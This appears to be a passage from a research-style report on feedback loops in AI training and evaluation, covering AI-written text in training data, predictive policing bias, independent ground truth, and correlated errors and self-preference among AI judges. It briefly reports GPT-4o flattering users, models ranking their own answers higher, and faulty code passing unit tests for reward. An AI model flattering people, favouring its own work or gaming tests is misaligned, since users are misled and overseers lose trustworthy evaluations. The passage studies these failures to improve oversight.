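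Wang and colleagues simulated a small shared web, starting with 20 posts about cryptocurrency (seven positive, seven neutral and six negative). In each round, three models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral read a random half of the posts and wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects. Each model then added a sentence to the collection. Over 60 rounds, a measure of the distance between the models' answers fell from about 20 to about 5. By the end, the models were giving nearly identical answers, and each model's answers varied less from one attempt to the next.

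The experiment did not retrain the models, so it resembles assistants searching the web more than it resembles pretraining. Its design also encouraged agreement. No person added a post after the start, so by round 60 about 90 percent of the collection was AI-written. Each model read 10 posts at first and about 100 by the end, which gave the three models increasingly similar material. The experiment shows how a shared pool of posts can lead different models to agree on one narrow question, but not how quickly this would happen on a web where people keep writing.

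Liu and Han retrained three models on a shared pool. With a repeated seed, two of the models lost variety and shifted the content of the whole pool, whereas all three kept their variety with separate seeds. One developer's faulty software could similarly affect other developers who never used it, although its output would be a much smaller share of the text on the real web.

### Filters, labels and old archives

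Developers can try to remove AI text before training. If 330 of 1,000 English pages contained AI text, a detector with the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for English would remove about 240 of them, along with about 30 human-written pages. The AI share would fall from 33 to about 12 percent. In other languages, the same detector would miss nearly two-thirds of AI text, and on bilingual pages it would discard more than a quarter of human-written text.

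Filtering also biases the text that remains, because a filter keeps AI text that resembles human writing and removes human writing that resembles AI text. Over many rounds, this could push models toward the style that the filter classifies as human, as with the imperfect verifiers discussed earlier.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections of documents instead of single pages, so that errors on individual documents partly cancel out. The score measures how far a collection is from human text that predates widespread AI writing, based on the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small models disagree about how predictable the text is. In small tests, it ranked collections by how much AI text they contained, even when that text came from a held-out family of models.

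They did not establish that filtering produces a better model, since the AI text did not reduce accuracy in their fine-tuning test. The test did show a risk in removing more data than was actually AI-written. Developers also add AI text on purpose, as the K2 Team did. Whether a text contains correct information from outside the model probably matters more than whether a person or an AI wrote it.

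Labels could replace some of this guesswork. One kind of label is a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that a detector with the right key can recognise. Dolezal and colleagues warn that people can easily get around text watermarks. Liu and Han cite research showing that models trained on watermarked text learn the watermark, so it could spread to other companies' models and stop identifying its source. Dolezal and colleagues suggest certifying human-written text instead. A signature alone would not be enough for this, since people can sign text they copied from an assistant.

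Archives from before 2022 avoid most of these problems. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial AI-text detector on 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021, and it flagged only two. Developers can include this text in every training run, which keeps rare phrases from disappearing for good. But the archives contain nothing about later events, laws or software, so for those subjects developers depend on recent pages, where AI text is most common.

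### When models learn from text about AI

People also write about AI systems, and models train on what they write. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that text about AI in the training data affects how models behave. Patrol software, by contrast, takes only recorded incidents as input, so it cannot change where it sends officers in response to a newspaper report about its bias.

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered its users, and journalists and researchers wrote about the behaviour at length. A later model that trains on their articles learns that AI assistants tend to flatter people. Since it also learns that it is an AI assistant, it might become more likely to flatter people itself. Accurate reports of one model's fault could therefore help cause the same fault in another. Stories about helpful and honest assistants could have the opposite effect.

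This differs from subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that contain no mention of it. It also differs from model collapse, because a person may have written every word and all of it may be true. A filter for AI-written text would leave these articles in place. A developer could remove them by subject, but the next model would then have less training data about how AI systems fail, a subject its users may well ask about.

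## Detecting runaway feedback with independent ground truth

Testing a model on held-out data, the usual check, will not reveal that a feedback loop has distorted it if those data come from the same loop. Suppose districts A and B have the same crime rate, but B gets 90 percent of the patrols because of chance events early on. About 90 percent of the logged incidents will then be in B. If the police department trains a model on four-fifths of the log and tests it on the rest, the model will correctly predict that about 90 percent of the remaining incidents are in B, so the test will not reveal that the crime rates are equal.

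A longer log would have the same gap. Ensign and colleagues contrast this with an officer who picks a district at random each day. That officer's records would eventually show that the rates are equal. Taking more votes from a model has the same weakness as extending the log, since it only confirms the answer the model already gives most often.

### Three conditions

To find such errors, a developer needs evidence about the quantity of interest that the system does not influence, either in how the evidence is collected or in what it contains. This independent ground truth has to meet three conditions.

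- The system does not choose the cases. A bank breaks this condition if it checks its credit model only against its own borrowers.
- The system does not affect the outcome. Interest rates set by a bank's model, for example, affect who defaults.
- Nobody trains the system on the result or uses the result to choose between versions of it.

Developers can easily break the rule against selection by accident. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model that all answer 70 percent of questions correctly, tests each on a different random set of 500 questions, and releases the one with the best score. That version will typically score about 74 percent by luck alone, but it would score about 70 percent on a fresh set of questions.

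Independent evidence can still be inaccurate, but it is useful because its errors have different causes from the system's, so the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

### The survey behind the Oakland study

Lum and Isaac could detect the skew in Oakland's drug records because the National Survey on Drug Use and Health covers drug use that people report themselves, whether or not the police know about it. They combined the 2011 survey with demographic data from the city, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. According to HRDAG, they also used a synthetic population based on census data, and chose police records from 2010 and 2011 to match the dates of the other sources.

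The survey came close to meeting all three conditions. Patrol locations did not determine who was surveyed, patrols probably had little effect on whether residents used drugs, and the policing algorithm was not trained on the answers.

But the survey has errors of its own. SAMHSA, the US health agency that runs it, states that it leaves out homeless people who are not in shelters, active-duty military personnel, and people in institutions such as jails and hospitals. People who cannot answer in English or Spanish are eligible but cannot complete it. Snyder (2026) notes in *SAMHSA Releases Annual National Survey on Drug Use and Health* that the results also rest on self-reports. Some people presumably hide their drug use. Since 2021, when SAMHSA began combining online and in-person interviews, more people have quit before finishing. The 2025 edition had 60,447 completed interviews, down from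 about 70,000 in recent years, according to Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact*.

Leaving out people in jail makes the survey slightly less independent of policing, because the sample loses more drug users from groups that police arrest more often. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* states that the estimates behind the map of Oakland also assume people commit drug crimes where they live, an assumption the survey could not test. If buyers travel to a few streets, drug crime is more concentrated than the places where drug users live.

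These errors would matter more in a close comparison than in Oakland, where drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two areas as elsewhere, while estimated drug use varied little. Even if the survey had missed half the users in those two areas and none elsewhere, correcting it would only double their estimated drug use. Arrests relative to drug use would still be about 100 times as high there as elsewhere.

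### The cost of an audit

Where no survey exists, a police department can create its own ground truth by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places and recording every visit, including those that find nothing. The number of visits it needs in each area is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true chances that a visit finds an incident. The factor 7.85 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of reporting one where none exists.

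| True rates in the two areas | Random visits needed in each |
|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

With one random visit per area per day, it would take 40 years to distinguish a rate of 10 percent from a rate of 11 percent. A lender that approves applicants at random would need equally large samples to tell those rates apart.

Detecting runaway feedback takes far fewer random visits, because the log is far from the truth once feedback has run away. Suppose B has ended up with 99 percent of the log. Someone who read the log as a measure of crime would conclude that a visit to A finds an incident about 0.1 percent of the time, when the true rate is 10 percent. Fifty random visits to A would find at least two incidents with a probability of 97 percent. If the log were right, that probability would be about 0.1 percent. So a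 department can check whether its system has run away even if it can't make enough random visits to measure the exact difference between two similar districts.

### Measuring feedback from two retrainings

Hardt describes a test that needs no outside data at all. In his model of retraining, the stable signal is the same in every round, so it cancels out when one subtracts each prediction from the next. That leaves the strength of the feedback,

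b = (1 + δ) × second change / first change,

where δ is the penalty on large predictions, or zero if there is none.

For example, suppose a platform's predicted watch time for a video goes from 5.00 minutes to 5.30 and then to 5.57 over two retrainings. The second change, 0.27, is 0.9 times the first, 0.30, so b is 0.9 if the platform used no penalty. If it used a penalty of 0.5, b is 1.35, and retraining would run away without the penalty.

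The three predictions also show where retraining will settle. The stable signal contributes 5.30 − 0.9 × 5.00 = 0.80 minutes, so the predictions will settle at 0.80/(1 − 0.9) = 8 minutes. The platform could switch to that prediction at once instead of waiting dozens of rounds. To estimate the 0.9 from many videos, it would sum the products of each video's two changes and divide by the sum of the squared first changes, weighting each video in both sums by how common it is in a fixed reference population.

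The calculation assumes that

- the outcome really is a signal plus a fixed multiple of the prediction,
- every kind of case keeps appearing in the data,
- each retraining has enough data to find the exact average, and
- neither the signal nor b changes between rounds.

Small errors matter when feedback is strong. If sampling noise made the second change 0.28, the estimate of b would rise only to 0.93, but the predicted end point would rise from 8 to 9.5 minutes.

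A changing environment is a more basic problem. Suppose b is really 0.5, so that a first change of 0.30 should lead to a second of 0.15. If people also watch the video for 0.12 minutes longer because its subject is in the news that month, the second change is 0.27, and the formula again gives 0.9. The same three predictions can therefore come from strong feedback in a stable environment or moderate feedback in a changing one. Hardt shows that one series of retrainings cannot distinguish the two without further assumptions about how the signal and the feedback change.

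An experiment could separate them in simple cases. If the platform kept using the old model for a random group of users, changes in that group's watch time would come from the environment, provided b stayed the same and the two groups did not influence each other. But even a correct estimate of b shows only how strongly predictions affect outcomes, not whether the stable signal measures the right thing.

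### Other models as a check

AI developers often use one model to check another, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers.

| | Questions | Both picked the same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
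|---|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This biases a model that grades others by comparing their answers with its own. It marks a shared mistake as correct, and it marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. As a result, graders overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

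Random picks are a low standard for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that agreement should be judged against how attractive each question's wrong options are. This adjustment matters for explaining why models agree, but much less for using one model to check another, because a wrong answer that both models choose passes the check whatever the reason they chose it.

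Figures for newer models are no better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

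where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these three, it comes to 1.4.

The judges also made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If each judge is wrong in 8 percent of cases, two independent judges would both be wrong in 0.64 percent. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 5 percent of cases, so when one judge is wrong, a second makes the same error about six times in ten.

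Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10 percent of labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested ten less accurate judges built on smaller open models. Labelling mistakes could account for a larger share of the strongest models' few errors.

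Adding weaker models makes a panel's errors more varied but doesn't always improve its decisions. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right in 91.5 percent of 400 cases, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong models alone. On 300 safety-related cases, the mixed panel did better and was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the strong models.

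In specialised subjects, a majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but it was not possible to tell which one from the votes.

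*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives examples of science problems on which all four models in a panel gave the same wrong answer. In one, all four counted a machine's revolutions using the same setup and got 2,500 instead of the reference answer of 3,536, so no check based on agreement could have flagged the problem.

### Graders that favour their own answers

A model is an even less independent judge of its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. To avoid mistaking a deserved high rank for favouritism, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

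All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Naming the source of each answer reduced the effect slightly. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted when judges graded against a rubric, and that it was much stronger for outputs the judge identified as its own.

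The effect does not appear everywhere. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong tendency for judges to pass responses from their own family of models. Its judges decided whether a response was acceptable, which may depend less on preference than ranking eight competent answers does. But a developer cannot know in advance whether its task will show the effect. If it uses a model's rankings to choose the next model's training data, even a mild preference can build up over several versions.

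### Human labels that contain AI answers

Human labels are not always independent, because some annotators ask a model for the answer. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and careful annotators would catch every mistake. If 30 percent of the labels are copies of the model's own answers, the annotators will catch only about 70 of the mistakes, and the measured error rate will fall from 10 to 7 percent.

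How often survey participants write answers with AI depends heavily on where researchers recruit them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasted text in an online survey in July and August 2025. They estimated that 8 percent of participants recruited on Prolific wrote answers with AI, compared with 84 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, though each group had only about 50 people. They detected no AI use in another Prolific group that they had asked not to use it.

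Two other studies of survey answers also found low rates for most sources. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined 928 Prolific participants from mid-2025 and concluded that about 9 percent had pasted in answers from AI or some other outside source. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for that study and built the detector it used.

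All these figures come from surveys, so the rate among people who label AI training data could be quite different. But some evidence suggests that the problem reaches training data. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Fifty-eight had used such answers to evaluate models and 38 to train them. Forty-four had noticed AI-written responses, and about one in seven of those researchers had kept some in the data without special treatment.

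Ordinary quality checks may make this worse. In the study of 928 participants, those who outsourced their answers scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. A company that kept only its best-scoring annotators could therefore end up with more answers copied from AI.

Honest workers are also not always accurate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that online workers agreed with the original human coders less often than AI models did. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that typical agreement between online workers and experts on how much empathy a message expresses was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that makes a few familiar errors and people who make many unrelated ones, though averaging people's answers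 can reduce the unrelated errors.

### What remains independent for advanced AI

The best remaining sources each cover only some tasks.

| Source | Tasks for which it exists | How it can lose its independence |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests | Mathematics, factual questions and programs with known right answers | Questions leak into training data, or developers choose versions by their scores |
| Delayed outcomes | Forecasts, purchases, code in use and some medical decisions | The system's advice changes the outcome |
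| Formal proof | Mathematics and software with an exact specification | A model also writes the statement or specification |
| Expert review | Medical and legal advice, research and long written work | Experts consult the model or see its judgement first |

A sealed test works best if an outside body holds the questions and reports results rarely. Each time a developer changes a model in response to a score, the test becomes a little more like training data. Forecasting questions also avoid leaks, because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its prediction.

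Delayed outcomes are most useful when the system cannot influence them, as when it forecasts the weather. We also see outcomes only for the action someone took, so we can rarely tell from them when an assistant has wrongly talked a user out of something.

Even a sound proof checker cannot establish that the theorem is the one people wanted to prove. For example, a program may provably return a sorted list and still be wrong if the specification does not require it to keep all the original entries. Unit tests are easier to write, but faulty programs can pass them and be rewarded.

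For most advice and open-ended writing, expert review is the only one of these sources available soon after the model answers. It is slow, and a developer can ignore it, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. It also takes large samples to detect small differences. If two versions of a medical assistant make serious mistakes in 10 and 11 percent of their answers, detecting the difference with separate random samples would again take about 14,700 reviews per version. At ten minutes per review, that is about 4,900 hours of physicians' time in total. Having experts compare both versions' answers to the same questions could reduce the number of reviews needed.

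Developers can get by with fewer expert reviews if they use experts to correct an AI grader instead of replacing it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure AI graders' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. Suppose an AI grader passes 90 percent of 10,000 answers, and experts review a random 400 of them. They reject 16 that the grader passed and accept 4 that it failed. The grader's pass rate was therefore too high by 12 in 400, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 87 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Using the experts' 400 verdicts alone would give a margin of more than 3 points. Kim and colleagues advise making a separate correction for each combination of grader and model, since a grader overrates some models and underrates others.

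The 400 answers have to be a random sample of all the answers. If the developer sent experts only the cases on which several AI graders disagree, because those look most likely to contain mistakes, the experts would never see the answers that all the graders wrongly accept. The developer would then have no data on the errors that the graders share.
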